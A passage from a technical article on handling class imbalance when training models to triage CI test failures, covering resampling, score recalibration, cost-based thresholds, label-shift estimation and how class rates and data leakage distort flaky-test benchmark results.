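| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using balanced sampling and logit adjustment together gave the best accuracy on rare classes but lowered accuracy on common ones by about 14 points or more. Balanced sampling had already removed the effect of class size, so the logit adjustment corrected for it a second time. In the running example, the two together would make a model answer as though 60% of failures were defects and less than 1% were flaky.

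A third approach separates the part of the network that extracts features from the part that chooses a class. Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tried various sampling methods and found that training on the natural mix produced the best features. The imbalance did its damage mainly in the final choice. They therefore trained the whole network on the natural mix, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on balanced samples. With K classes, the second stage minimises

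$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\ell_i$$

A cheaper alternative skips the retraining and rescales the last layer's vector w_k for each class, dividing it by a power of its length:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert^{\tau}}$$

This helps when common classes have longer vectors and therefore higher scores. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls this work the pioneer of two-stage training and lists several later refinements. The approach suits triage because the first stage uses every flaky failure and the second needs little computation. But retraining the last layer can't separate defects from faulty tests if both have the same features.

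### Quotas within a class

A training set can have the right number of flaky failures and still leave out some kinds entirely. In the TELUS study, Aïdasso and colleagues sorted 4,511 flaky job failures into 46 categories by cause. The five most frequent categories accounted for 41% of the failures, while seven categories had fewer than ten examples each and one had a single example. If someone drew 100 of these failures at random to balance a training set, they would miss about 17 of the 46 categories on average.

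Sampling categories in proportion to their frequency isn't necessarily right either, because the most frequent categories weren't always the most costly. Aïdasso and colleagues estimated each category's cost from machine time and from the delay between the first failure and the last rerun, priced at an engineer's wage. Three of the five most costly categories were not among the five most frequent.

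| Category | Failures | Estimated cost | Cost per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or missing environment variable (a setting the job reads) | 673 | $444,689 | $661 |
| Lost connection to Docker (software that runs jobs in isolation) | 325 | $146,641 | $451 |
| Job ran out of time | 306 | $399,577 | $1,306 |
| Error on the server that stores job images | 213 | $197,699 | $928 |
| Flaky test | 179 | $52,484 | $293 |
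| Failure to install other software the job needs | 124 | $227,253 | $1,833 |

The dollar amounts are rough, since the delays include nights and weekends, but they are good enough for comparing categories. The age of the failures matters too. Lost Docker connections were the second most frequent category, yet none had occurred for more than two years. About 7% of the flaky examples in a random sample would come from a problem that had probably gone away. Aïdasso and colleagues combined recency, frequency and cost to pick 14 priority categories, and *FlakeRanker* (2025) makes their labelling and ranking tool available.

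A team could use the same information to set quotas. With room for 1,000 flaky failures, it might take up to ten from every category, which would use 424 places in the TELUS data. It could then divide the other 576 among the recent and costly categories. These quotas would still miss some causes, because the labelling tool searches logs for known patterns, and 14% of the failures with logs matched none.

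Quotas matter even more for defects. If 60 of the 100 defect failures come from one bad change, a model may learn to recognise that change and little else. Capping the number of failures from any one bug prevents this, and makes the training data more varied than copying the whole class would.

Quotas change the mix of categories within a class as well as how common the class is, so class totals alone are not enough to convert scores back to the real rates. The team has to record what fraction of each category it kept.

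### A procedure for choosing a mix

1. Set aside validation and test data at the real rates before any resampling. Keep failures from the same bug together, so that near-copies don't end up in both training and test data.
2. Count separate bugs, not failures. If there are only a few dozen, finding more will probably help more than any change of mix. Look for them among random failures as well as flagged ones.
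3. Train a first model on all the data at the natural mix. Continue until its results on the rare class stop improving on the validation data, which may be well after overall accuracy has levelled off.
4. Check which causes are missing or dominate their class. Add minimum quotas and caps, and record the fraction kept from each category.
5. Train further models with a at 0.5 and at 0. Use weights if the model can't fit all its training data. For a large network, compare undersampling with retraining only the last layer, and don't correct for class size twice.
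6. Compare the models by how many defects each finds when it flags the same number of failures. A comparison at a threshold of 0.5 would mostly measure how far each mix had shifted the scores. Repeat the training several times with different random starting points.
7. Keep the natural mix unless another one wins by clearly more than the variation between runs. If two other mixes do equally well, prefer the one closer to the natural rates, since its scores will need less correction.

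## Converting scores back to the real rates and setting a threshold

After training on a changed mix of examples, a team still has to convert the model's scores into probabilities that hold at the real rates and decide how high a probability justifies an investigation.

### Undoing the change of mix

By Bayes' rule, a model's odds are a likelihood ratio times the prior odds in its training set. If each class looks the same in training and in use, the likelihood ratio is still right and only the prior odds need replacing:

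$$\text{real odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\text{real prior odds}}{\text{training prior odds}}$$

The balanced model gave failures with the error message a 92.3% chance of being defects, which is odds of 12 to 1. The real prior odds are 1 to 99 and the training prior odds were 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 12 to 99. That is a probability of 12/111, or 10.8%, the same as a model trained at the real rates would give.

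With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its real rate divided by its training share, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, a model trained on equal shares of the four causes might give a failure a 40% chance of being flaky, a 40% chance of being a defect and a 10% chance of each other cause. The correction changes the chance of a flaky failure to 96.5% and the chance of a defect to 1.1%.

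Weiss and Provost warn that in the two-class case it is easy to mistakenly use shares where the formula needs odds. Raising defects from 1% to 50% of the training set multiplied their share by 50 but their odds by 99. Dividing the model's odds by 50 instead of 99 would give the message a score of 19.4%, almost twice the right figure. When Weiss and Provost trained decision trees on balanced data, correcting the scores properly cut the error rate by a relative 10.6% over their 26 data sets and made results worse on only one.

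Sipka and colleagues found that correcting the old model's scores worked better than retraining at the new rates. They trained networks on pictures with one class mix and tested them on pictures with another. The table shows accuracy on the new mix.

| Pictures and change of mix | Scores left alone | Scores corrected | Network retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, uneven to equal | 31.7% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
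| CIFAR-100, equal to uneven | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Places365, uneven to equal | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, uneven to equal | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

They retrained only once per data set, but most of the gaps are large. Accuracy also depended on how they measured the training share. On Places365, dividing by each class's share of the labels gave an accuracy of 28.0%. Dividing by the network's average prediction for each class on its training data gave 33.0%, presumably because the network hadn't learned the class shares exactly.

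The same problem can arise with class weights. If the effect of a weight of 99 has partly faded during long training, dividing the odds by 99 corrects too much. A team can check for this by comparing the average corrected score with the share of defects in validation data at the real rates. Quotas within a class need a finer correction. If the model predicts categories, the team can correct each category as though it were a class and then add up the probabilities. If it predicts only "defect" or "other", the team has to refit the scores to validation data.

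### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let p be the corrected probability that a failure is a defect. Dismissing the failure has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed defect, c_miss. Investigating it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a needless investigation, c_needless. Investigating is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{needless}}}{c_{\text{needless}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

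If a missed defect costs 50 and a needless investigation costs 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Failures with the error message have a 10.8% chance of being a defect, well above the threshold, and failures without it have a 0.4% chance, which is below. The table below compares the possible policies for the 10,000 failures. The last row is the classifier that flagged 300 failures, 80 of them correctly.

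| Policy | Needless investigations | Missed defects | Total cost | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 99% |
| Investigate everything | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Investigate failures with the message | 495 | 40 | 2,495 | 94.7% |
| Investigate what the classifier flags | 220 | 20 | 1,220 | 97.6% |

Dismissing every failure is the most accurate policy, but it costs twice as much as following the message alone. The cost ratio of 50 is a guess, but a rough guess is enough, because following the message costs less than dismissing every failure or investigating every failure as long as a missed defect costs between about 8 and 235 times as much as a needless investigation.

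Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that tables of costs are often incoherent because people measure the entries from different baselines. The costs for a well-known German credit dataset charge the lender 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the lender's cash is the same after either refusal. The triage costs have a similar flaw, because they charge nothing for an investigation that finds a defect, although reading the log takes the same time either way. If every investigation costs 1, the threshold is 1/50 instead of 1/51. The difference hardly matters here, but if a missed defect cost only 3, the same correction would raise the threshold from 25% to 33%.

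Elkan also shows how to get the same decisions by changing the training mix and leaving the threshold at 0.5. The team multiplies the number of common cases by the odds at the threshold it wants, here 1 to 50, and so trains on 100 defects and 198 other failures. Training on a balanced set of 100 each with the same 0.5 threshold treats a missed defect as 99 times as bad as a needless investigation, and many teams that balance their classes have probably never considered whether they agree with that ratio.

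### The case against rebalancing

Adjusting the threshold can have the same effect as rebalancing the training data, so Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is. Medical statisticians have since gone further, arguing that rebalancing makes the predicted probabilities less accurate and has no benefit.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. They trained logistic regression on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. With a threshold of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression on the original data caught only 31% of the cancers. Lowering its threshold to 19.2%, the malignancy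 rate in the training data, raised that to between 69% and 75%, as did rebalancing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5. The two approaches had similar false alarm rates.

The rebalanced models' probabilities were far too high. The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount you would have to add to every log-odds score to make the predictions right on average. It was close to zero for models trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing. A doctor who took the scores literally would send too many women for specialist surgery. At thresholds of 30% and above, using a rebalanced model was worse than treating nobody.

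These intercepts are almost exactly what the prior correction predicts. The training data had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, and the logarithm of 518/2,177 is −1.44. In the researchers' simulations where 1% of patients had the disease, the typical intercept after rebalancing was −4.5 or lower, close to the predicted correction of −4.6. So most of the harm comes from omitting this correction, which takes one line of arithmetic. When the researchers refitted the intercept to the original data, it was within 0.07 of zero in nearly every case.

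Shifting the intercept doesn't fix everything, though. Even after the average was right, SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling left high scores too high and low scores too low. Undersampling often lowered the AUC, especially when the disease was rare and the training set small. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that rebalancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves the ranking.

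Their study covered only logistic regression, but *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with eight types of model, including neural networks and tree ensembles, on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. All three worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Here too, the prior correction accounts for much of the damage. In a model of coronary artery disease, where 11.1% of the patients had the disease, oversampling produced an intercept of −2.08, which is the logarithm of 11.1/88.9.

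Andersen and colleagues compared the models before any such correction, so their Brier scores overstate the harm of rebalancing for a team that corrects its scores. But they also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration couldn't fully repair the rebalanced models.

Rebalancing did improve one model's ranking of patients, as measured by AUC. The model was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, and only 1.85% of its 3.7 million cases were positive. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, from 0.22 to 0.19. AUC counts every pair of cases equally, while average precision depends mostly on the cases with the highest scores, which are the ones that would set off an alarm. Average precision is therefore more relevant to a triage team that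 reads the top few hundred logs.

### When rebalancing still helps

The usual argument for just moving the threshold depends on the model being able to represent the true probabilities. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that with enough data, a threshold on such a model gives the decisions with the lowest expected loss, however the errors are weighted. They also show that this result fails when the model is too simple to represent those probabilities.

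Dmochowski and colleagues give an example with two measurements and a model that can only separate the classes with a straight line. Members of the first class vary more on the first measurement, and members of the second class vary more on the second. If missing a member of the first class is much worse than a false alarm, the model should rule that class out only when the second measurement is extreme, so the best line is nearly horizontal. If false alarms are much worse, the model should predict the first class only when the first measurement is extreme, so the best line is nearly vertical. They prefer weighting errors by severity during training because it can change the line's angle, while moving the threshold only shifts the line.

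This is a weakness in the objection, but the medical results suggest it's often a small one. Several of the models in those studies were simple and must have been wrong in some respects, yet rebalancing hardly ever improved their AUC.

A threshold is also useless if the model gives every case the same score. Elkan notes that C4.5, a popular program for growing decision trees, often prunes a tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare, so no threshold can separate defects from anything else. Elkan prefers to prune less, but rebalancing before pruning would also help. Neural networks that stop training too early, or that merge their rare classes, have a similar problem. The medical studies provide little evidence about these cases because most of their models used a modest number of well-chosen measurements and didn't have to learn which features of raw text matter.

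Rebalancing can also save money, since dropping 90% of the flaky failures makes training much faster even if it adds no accuracy.

A triage team should therefore keep the natural mix unless a model trained on another mix finds more defects for the same number of investigations. Worse calibration is a poor reason to reject a rebalanced model, since most of the drop is easy to reverse. But a team that skips the correction would be better off not rebalancing.

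### Estimating a base rate that has moved

All of this requires the current base rate, which a team may not know. Labels arrive late, and a new release can double the number of defects in a week. If the prior-shift assumption holds, the team can estimate the new rate from unlabelled failures.

The simplest method uses the share of failures that the model flags. Let r be the share of defects it flags, a the share of other failures it flags, and π the unknown base rate. The overall share flagged is

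$$f = r\pi + a(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f-a}{r-a}$$

Suppose the rule flags every failure with the error message, so r is 60% and a is 5%. At a base rate of 1%, it flags about 5.6% of failures. If it flags 8% this month, the new base rate is (8 − 5)/(60 − 5), or 5.5%. For several classes, the method replaces the table of flag rates with a confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class, and inverts it.

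The estimate is sensitive to small errors. With 1,000 failures, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2.4% to 8.5%. If a is really 6%, the estimate falls to 3.7%. If the rule flags only 4% of failures, the formula gives −1.8%, which is impossible. With two classes, one can replace a negative result with zero, but with many classes the error also affects the other classes' rates. Sipka and colleagues found that on ImageNet, correcting the scores with rates from plain inversion reduced accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%. Their version finds the rates that best explain the model's answers while keeping every rate at zero or above. With the full scores, it reached 35.9%, compared with 37.3% for the true rates.

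The other standard method also uses the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described it in 2002. It works as follows:

1. Start with the base rate from the training set.
2. Correct every new failure's score to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
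4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, 8% of failures start with a score of 10.8% and the rest with 0.4%, for an average of 1.25%. Correcting the scores to that rate raises the average to 1.55%, the next round raises it to 1.87%, and it eventually settles at 5.5%. This result matches the first method's because the example has only one clue. With many clues, the scores carry more information than a yes-or-no flag, so the iterative method can be more precise.

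It needs well-calibrated scores, because if the scores are generally too high, their average will be too. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found this bias in networks even after temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one number. Its remedy adds a separate adjustment for each class. But Sipka and colleagues found that this often made results worse when the training classes were very uneven, as they are in triage. On ImageNet, the iterative method reached 34.6% accuracy without the remedy and 27.3% with it, probably because the class adjustments overfitted the validation data. They suggest using the iterative method for small samples and not estimating the real rates at all for extremely small ones.

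A newer method, from Zhang, Batista and Kanhere's *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), counts the model's most confident answers instead of averaging the scores. It then works through the less confident answers and updates the rates after each. It beat the iterative method on two standard image datasets, but it assumes that the model is confident and right about most cases. A triage model may not meet that condition for the defect class. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts the iterative method to cases that arrive one at a time, which is closer to how test failures come in.

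### When the prior-shift assumption fails

Prior shift is a doubtful assumption for the "other" class, because that class mixes three causes and looks different when their proportions change. Suppose the message appears in 30% of infrastructure faults, 3% of flaky failures and 7.5% of faulty tests, which accounts for the 495 non-defects with the message in the example. If an unreliable network then raises the number of infrastructure faults from 700 to 1,800, the message appears in about 8% of all failures, and the formula again gives a base rate of about 5.5%. The true rate is 0.9%, because there are still 100 defects.

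The two explanations call for opposite policies. If 5.5% of failures are real defects, even a failure without the message has a 2.4% chance of being one, which is above the 2% threshold, so the team should investigate everything. If the network is to blame, the team should investigate only the failures with the message, which would cost about 2,800, compared with about 11,000 for investigating everything.

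Both explanations predict the same number of flags, so the team has to label a few failures to find out which is right. If the base rate has risen to 5.5%, about 41% of the failures with the message are defects, compared with 7% if the network is the cause. Among 20 randomly chosen failures with the message, the team should find about eight defects in the first case and one or two in the second. Estimating all four rates separately would also avoid the error, if the model can tell the four causes apart.

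Some departures from prior shift are less harmful. According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), the iterative method still finds the right rates if both classes change in appearance but the likelihood ratio for each kind of case stays the same. Inverting the confusion matrix can give the wrong rates in that situation, because the share of each class that the model flags may change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the class rates depend on a known feature, so a triage team could use it if defects had become more common in one test suite but not in the others. None of these methods can handle a kind of defect that was absent from the training data.

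### SCOUT's calibration tests

The triage system SCOUT is a useful test of cost-based thresholds because Zhu and colleagues fixed its threshold in advance and measured the cost of its decisions. SCOUT predicts the chance p that a failure is flaky, and either reruns the job or passes it to a developer. Any rerun costs c_auto, rerunning a persistent failure costs a further c_fp, and sending a flaky failure to a developer costs c_fn. Rerunning is therefore cheaper when c_auto + (1 − p)c_fp is less than p × c_fn, which gives the threshold

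$$\tau^* = \frac{c_{\text{auto}} + c_{\text{fp}}}{c_{\text{fp}} + c_{\text{fn}}}$$

Zhu and colleagues set the costs at 0.15, 1 and 8, so SCOUT reruns a job when p is at least 1.15/9, or 12.8%. They trained a logistic regression on the earliest 60% of their simulated failures, calibrated it on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%. Its decisions cost 765.4 in total with the raw scores. Isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency without reversing the order of any two, reduced the cost to 496.9. Fitting a simple S-shaped curve instead reduced it to 538.4.

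The saving is smaller when the calibrated model is compared with rules that treat every failure the same way. The published costs imply that 81 of the 736 test failures were flaky. Rerunning all 736 would cost 765.4, exactly as much as using the raw scores. Sending them all to developers would cost 648. The calibrated model therefore saved 35% compared with the raw scores, but only 23% compared with the better constant rule. The table repeats this calculation for the other costs that Zhu and colleagues tried.

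| Costs | Threshold | Always rerun | Never rerun | Raw scores | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.128 | 765.4 | 648 | 765.4 | 496.9 |
| c_fn halved | 0.230 | 765.4 | 324 | 698.4 | 305.9 |
| c_fn doubled | 0.068 | 765.4 | 1,296 | 765.4 | 757.1 |
| c_auto doubled | 0.144 | 875.8 | 648 | 874.5 | 537.1 |

Calibration helped in every row. But when c_fn was halved or doubled, the calibrated model was only slightly better than the best constant rule, because it didn't rank failures well enough to do better.

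Calibration still mattered more than the type of model. Zhu and colleagues tried eight models, including tree ensembles and small neural networks. With raw scores, the models' costs ranged from 757 to 767. Isotonic regression lowered them to between 497 and 559, with plain logistic regression the lowest. Choosing a threshold for the raw scores on the same calibration data could have lowered costs about as much, because an isotonic curve never changes the ranking. With calibrated scores, though, a team can change its costs without searching for a new threshold.

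Calibration also helped on kinds of work that were absent from the calibration data, though less reliably. On new workloads, the total cost was 1,224.5 with the raw scores, 870.5 with isotonic regression, and 839.3 with the best method, a smooth curve called beta calibration. In a move from one database version to another, only 246 failures were available for calibration. The cost there was 930.5 with beta calibration and 998.8 with isotonic regression, which fits a more flexible curve and so needs more data.

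Zhu and colleagues also tested importance weighting, which gives more weight to calibration failures whose scores resemble those in the new workload. SCOUT normally turns this off when the old and new scores overlap too little. Forcing it on raised the cost for new workloads from 839.3 to 1,004.5 and calibration error from 0.024 to 0.062. Both higher figures are identical to those for another calibration method, a small decision tree, so the weights probably raised them by leading SCOUT to choose that tree. With so little overlap, a handful of the 497 calibration failures can receive most of the weight. Importance weighting also assumes that a given score corresponds to the same chance of flakiness in both workloads, which isn't true under prior shift.

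The best evidence from real projects comes from the GitHub Actions data, where beta calibration cut the cost from 728.8 to 589.5. That test could include only failures that somebody had rerun, about 11% of the total.

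## Testing the model at the rates it will meet

After setting a threshold, a team still needs to find out how well the model's decisions will work. The answer can depend heavily on the test set's class mix, even for the same model at the same threshold. Precision, accuracy and F1 change with the mix. Recall, AUC and the false-alarm rate (the share of other failures that the model wrongly flags) don't, as long as each class still contains the same kinds of failures in the same proportions.

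### One rule on two test sets

Take the rule that flags every failure with the error message, which appears in 60% of defects and 5% of other failures.

| Test set | Defects flagged | Others flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 defects, 5,000 others | 3,000 | 250 | 60% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| 100 defects, 9,900 others | 60 | 495 | 60% | 10.8% | 0.18 |

Someone who saw only the balanced test would expect the rule to find 12 defects for every wasted investigation, but in use it would waste more than eight investigations for every defect it found.

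With recall r, false-alarm rate a and base rate π, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

Published results often include only the precision and the test set's class mix. Readers can still convert that precision to the rates the model will meet using the formula that corrects a model's scores, with the precision in place of the score and the test set's class mix in place of the training mix.

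*Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) describes models that use past results and code changes to recognise flaky tests in a large industrial system. On data from 100 flaky and 100 non-flaky tests, the best model had an F1 score of 95.5%, which is about what five mistakes of each kind would give. If only 2.4% of tests were flaky, the same error rates would give a precision of 32% and an F1 score of 48%. The model would no longer look nearly perfect, but it could still be useful, since its flag would raise the chance that a test is flaky from 2.4% to 32%.

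### How many labelled failures a test needs

When defects are rare, other failures far outnumber them, so precision depends on the percentage of other failures that the classifier flags. That percentage is small, and small test sets measure it badly. The running example's classifier catches 80% of defects and flags 2.2% of other failures, which gives a precision of 27% at the real rates. Suppose a team tests it on 100 defects and 100 other failures. It should raise about two false alarms, but by chance it might raise one or four. With one, the test precision is 98.8%, which converts to 45% at the real rates. With four, it is 95.2%, which converts to 17%. About one time in ten, the classifier would raise no false alarms, and the formula would give a precision of 100% at any base rate.

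The industrial study's result has the same weakness. Five false alarms among 100 non-flaky tests are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At a base rate of 2.4%, precision could therefore be from 17% to 59%.

A random sample of failures has the real rates built in, but it needs to be large enough to contain plenty of defects. With D independent defects, the usual 95% margin of error for recall is about

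$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{D}}$$

Measuring a recall of 60% on 100 defects gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. At a 1% base rate, finding 100 defects takes 10,000 labelled failures. Halving the margin takes four times as many, or 400 defects and 40,000 failures. Precision is easier to measure because the rule flags 555 of the 10,000 failures, which gives a margin of 2.6 points.

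A team can reduce the work by estimating recall from all the defects it has on record and the false-alarm rate from a random sample of other failures, then combining the two with the formula. This works only if the recorded defects resemble the ones nobody noticed. If the team only needs the precision, it can investigate 400 randomly chosen flagged failures, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points.

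All these margins are too narrow if failures come in clusters. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examines 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects and finds that they often fail in clusters with a shared cause. Defect failures also cluster when one change breaks many tests. If 100 defect failures come from 20 bugs, and the model catches or misses each bug's failures together, the margin for recall is about 21 points instead of 10.

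### The F1 score of a constant answer

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR/(P + R). Even a model that has learned nothing can have a high F1 score when the positive class is common.

Suppose a share p of tests is flaky, and a rule calls a randomly chosen share q of all tests flaky. Its precision is p on average and its recall is q, so its F1 score is roughly 2pq/(p + q). This rises with q, so the best such rule calls every test flaky, with a score of

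$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The baseline F1 is 0.02 when 1% of cases belong to the class, 0.67 when half do and 0.92 when 85% do. The error-message rule's F1 of 0.73 on the balanced test set is therefore only slightly above the baseline, while its 0.18 at the real rates is about nine times the baseline. The rule is the same in both cases, so comparing F1 scores from test sets with different rates can be badly misleading.

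Weighted F1 adds another problem because it weights each class's F1 score by the size of the class. If 2.4% of tests are flaky, a predictor that always answers "non-flaky" has an F1 score of 0.988 for the non-flaky class and zero for the flaky class. Its weighted F1 is 0.976 × 0.988, or 0.964, even though it finds no flaky tests. Its macro F1, which counts both classes equally, would be 0.49.

### Why scores fell on FlakeBench

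In *Understanding and Improving Flaky Test Classification*, Rahman, Dutta and Shi (2025) aimed to test earlier models under more realistic conditions. Their benchmark, FlakeBench, contains 8,574 tests, of which only 280 (3.3%) are flaky. To find non-flaky tests, they excluded tests in the same test class (a group of tests in one source file) as a known flaky test, then ran each remaining candidate 100 times. According to the summary of the paper in *Shanto Rahman* (Rising Stars in EECS), the best earlier model's F1 score fell from 81.82% to 56.62%. Their own model, FlakyLens, reached 65.79%.

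It would be easy to attribute the fall to the realistic class rates, but Rahman and colleagues also used stricter splits between training and test data. The scores for each class suggest that false alarms from the large non-flaky class had little to do with it. Hoque and Ahmed (2026), in *NeuroFlake*, list them for Flakify, the model that scored 56.62%:

| Class | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Asynchronous wait (the test doesn't wait properly for something to finish) | 42.80% |
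| Concurrency (parallel threads interfere with each other) | 29.62% |
| Time | 72.55% |
| Unordered collections | 39.15% |
| Test order | 54.70% |
| Non-flaky | 100.00% |

Flakify almost never confused flaky tests with non-flaky ones. Its mistakes were about which kind of flakiness a test had. The non-flaky class raised the macro F1, since the five flaky classes had an average F1 of only 48%.

The class rates could still have made those five kinds harder to learn, because about 97% of the training examples were non-flaky. Ariful1904129's *CodeBERT for Flaky Test Categorisation (FlakeBench)*, a small independent reproduction, cut the non-flaky training examples from 4,972 to 800 and copied the flaky ones until each kind had 160. Macro F1 rose from 65.2% to 69.9%, a small gain compared with a fall of 25 points. The model given the rebalanced data also trained for longer than the first, and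 neither recognised any concurrency tests.

Gültekin and colleagues measured the effect of one experimental flaw without changing the class rates. Flakify's evaluation used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. But the program kept training the same model from one fold to the next, so after the first fold, the model was tested on data it had already been trained on. Resetting the model for each fold lowered its weighted F1 on one dataset from 0.95 to 0.88. On FlakeFlagger, a dataset of 21,661 tests, its F1 for the flaky class fell from 0.79 to 0.64.

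They then assigned each project entirely to either training or testing. The scores fell again, to 0.80 on the first dataset and 0.07 on FlakeFlagger. Always answering "flaky" would have scored 0.80 and 0.14. Stricter testing can therefore produce drops as large as the one on FlakeBench without any change in class rates. It probably explains much of the FlakeBench drop too, although the headline figures don't separate its effect from that of the changed class rates.

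### A benchmark with the rates upside down

Flakify had scored 0.95 on a dataset drawn from IDoFT, a public list of flaky tests. IDoFT contains no non-flaky tests, so Flakify used repaired versions of flaky tests as its non-flaky examples. Only some flaky tests had a suitable repair, so about 85% of the 3,813 examples were flaky, compared with roughly 2% to 4% of tests in ordinary test suites. The non-flaky examples also looked almost identical to flaky ones except for the repair, so a model could learn to recognise repairs.

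Gültekin and colleagues rebuilt the non-flaky class to find out how much this mattered. The result was C-IDoFT, the collection of 54,468 tests described earlier, whose non-flaky tests gave the same result in all 500 runs. The researchers intend it as a control for this experiment, not as a benchmark for others to use.

Both of their detectors use CodeBERT, a language model with 125 million parameters. Flakify+ gives errors on the rare class more weight, and FlakyLens+ uses focal loss. The table shows Flakify+'s results with both kinds of non-flaky example and two ways of splitting the data.

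| Non-flaky examples | Split | Weighted F1 | Best constant answer | Flaky-class F1 | Always "flaky" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired tests | Random | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| Repaired tests | By project | 0.79 | 0.78 | not given | not given |
| Tests that passed the rerun check | Random | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.746 | 0.047 |
| Tests that passed the rerun check | By project | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.035 | 0.054 |

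With repaired tests and a random split, the flaky-class score of 0.937 is only 0.021 above the score for always answering "flaky", so most of it comes from the 85% flaky rate. The 0.746 on the rebuilt data is much better evidence that the model learned something, because the baseline there is only 0.047.

What Flakify+ learned didn't carry over to other projects. Splitting the same tests by project, with the same overall flaky rate, reduced its score from 0.746 to 0.035. FlakyLens+ fell from 0.686 to 0.070. The baseline rose slightly, from 0.047 to 0.054, because it is an average over folds with different shares of flaky tests. FlakyLens+'s small lead over the baseline means little, since its score varied by more than that from fold to fold. Flakify+ found only about 2% of the flaky tests, and FlakyLens+ found about 12%.

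Anyone who looked only at weighted F1 would have missed this collapse, because Flakify+'s score fell only from 0.989 to 0.958. A predictor that always answered "non-flaky" would also score 0.958.

Mislabelled tests can't explain the low recall either. Some flaky tests that rarely fail may have passed all 500 runs and been labelled non-flaky, which would lower the measured precision. But recall depends only on the tests that developers had confirmed as flaky.

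Larger language models may not solve the problem. Gültekin and colleagues cite *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), in which GPT-4o and two other models did only slightly better than guessing. Those models are now old, but a better model given only test code still can't use information that the code doesn't contain.

### Why the same detectors scored 0.984

On FlakeBench, with projects kept separate, Flakify+ had a flaky-class F1 score of 0.984 and FlakyLens+ had 0.967. They found 261 of the 263 flaky tests that were short enough to use.

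This doesn't contradict the 56.62% that Rahman and colleagues reported, because they measured a different task. In a *Research Statement*, Rahman describes that figure as a macro-average F1 for identifying root causes. A model that labels an asynchronous-wait test as a concurrency test gets the root cause wrong, but it would be right in the study by Gültekin and colleagues, which asked only whether the test was flaky. The root-cause results also include a 100% score for non-flaky tests, which agrees with the near-perfect result from Gültekin and colleagues.

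The contrast with C-IDoFT needs another explanation, since both experiments used the same yes-or-no question. Gültekin and colleagues suggest that the choice of flaky tests made FlakeBench easier. Its flaky tests come from FlakyCat, a collection that includes only tests whose cause of flakiness was clear from the developer's fix. Such causes, like a badly timed wait, are often visible in the code. The detectors can't have succeeded by recognising particular projects, because most projects in FlakeBench have just one flaky test.

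But this may not be the whole explanation. Hoque and Ahmed point out that unordered collections also appear throughout non-flaky code, so their presence alone shouldn't separate the classes almost perfectly. The flaky and non-flaky tests also came from different sources, and the detectors may have picked up some incidental difference, such as formatting. Gültekin and colleagues recommend comparing the detectors with a simple model that only counts words, but leave this to future work. A high score from that model would suggest that the classes are easy to tell apart by vocabulary.

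They found an extreme accidental clue in the data for another detector, FlakyXBert. A preprocessing step had removed all the code from many tests in one project. After they repaired some corrupted rows, 32 of the 35 non-flaky training examples were empty, and none of the 36 flaky ones were. FlakyXBert's weighted F1 on that project rose from 0.31 to 0.94, though it only had to check whether a test contained any code.

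### Variants of training examples

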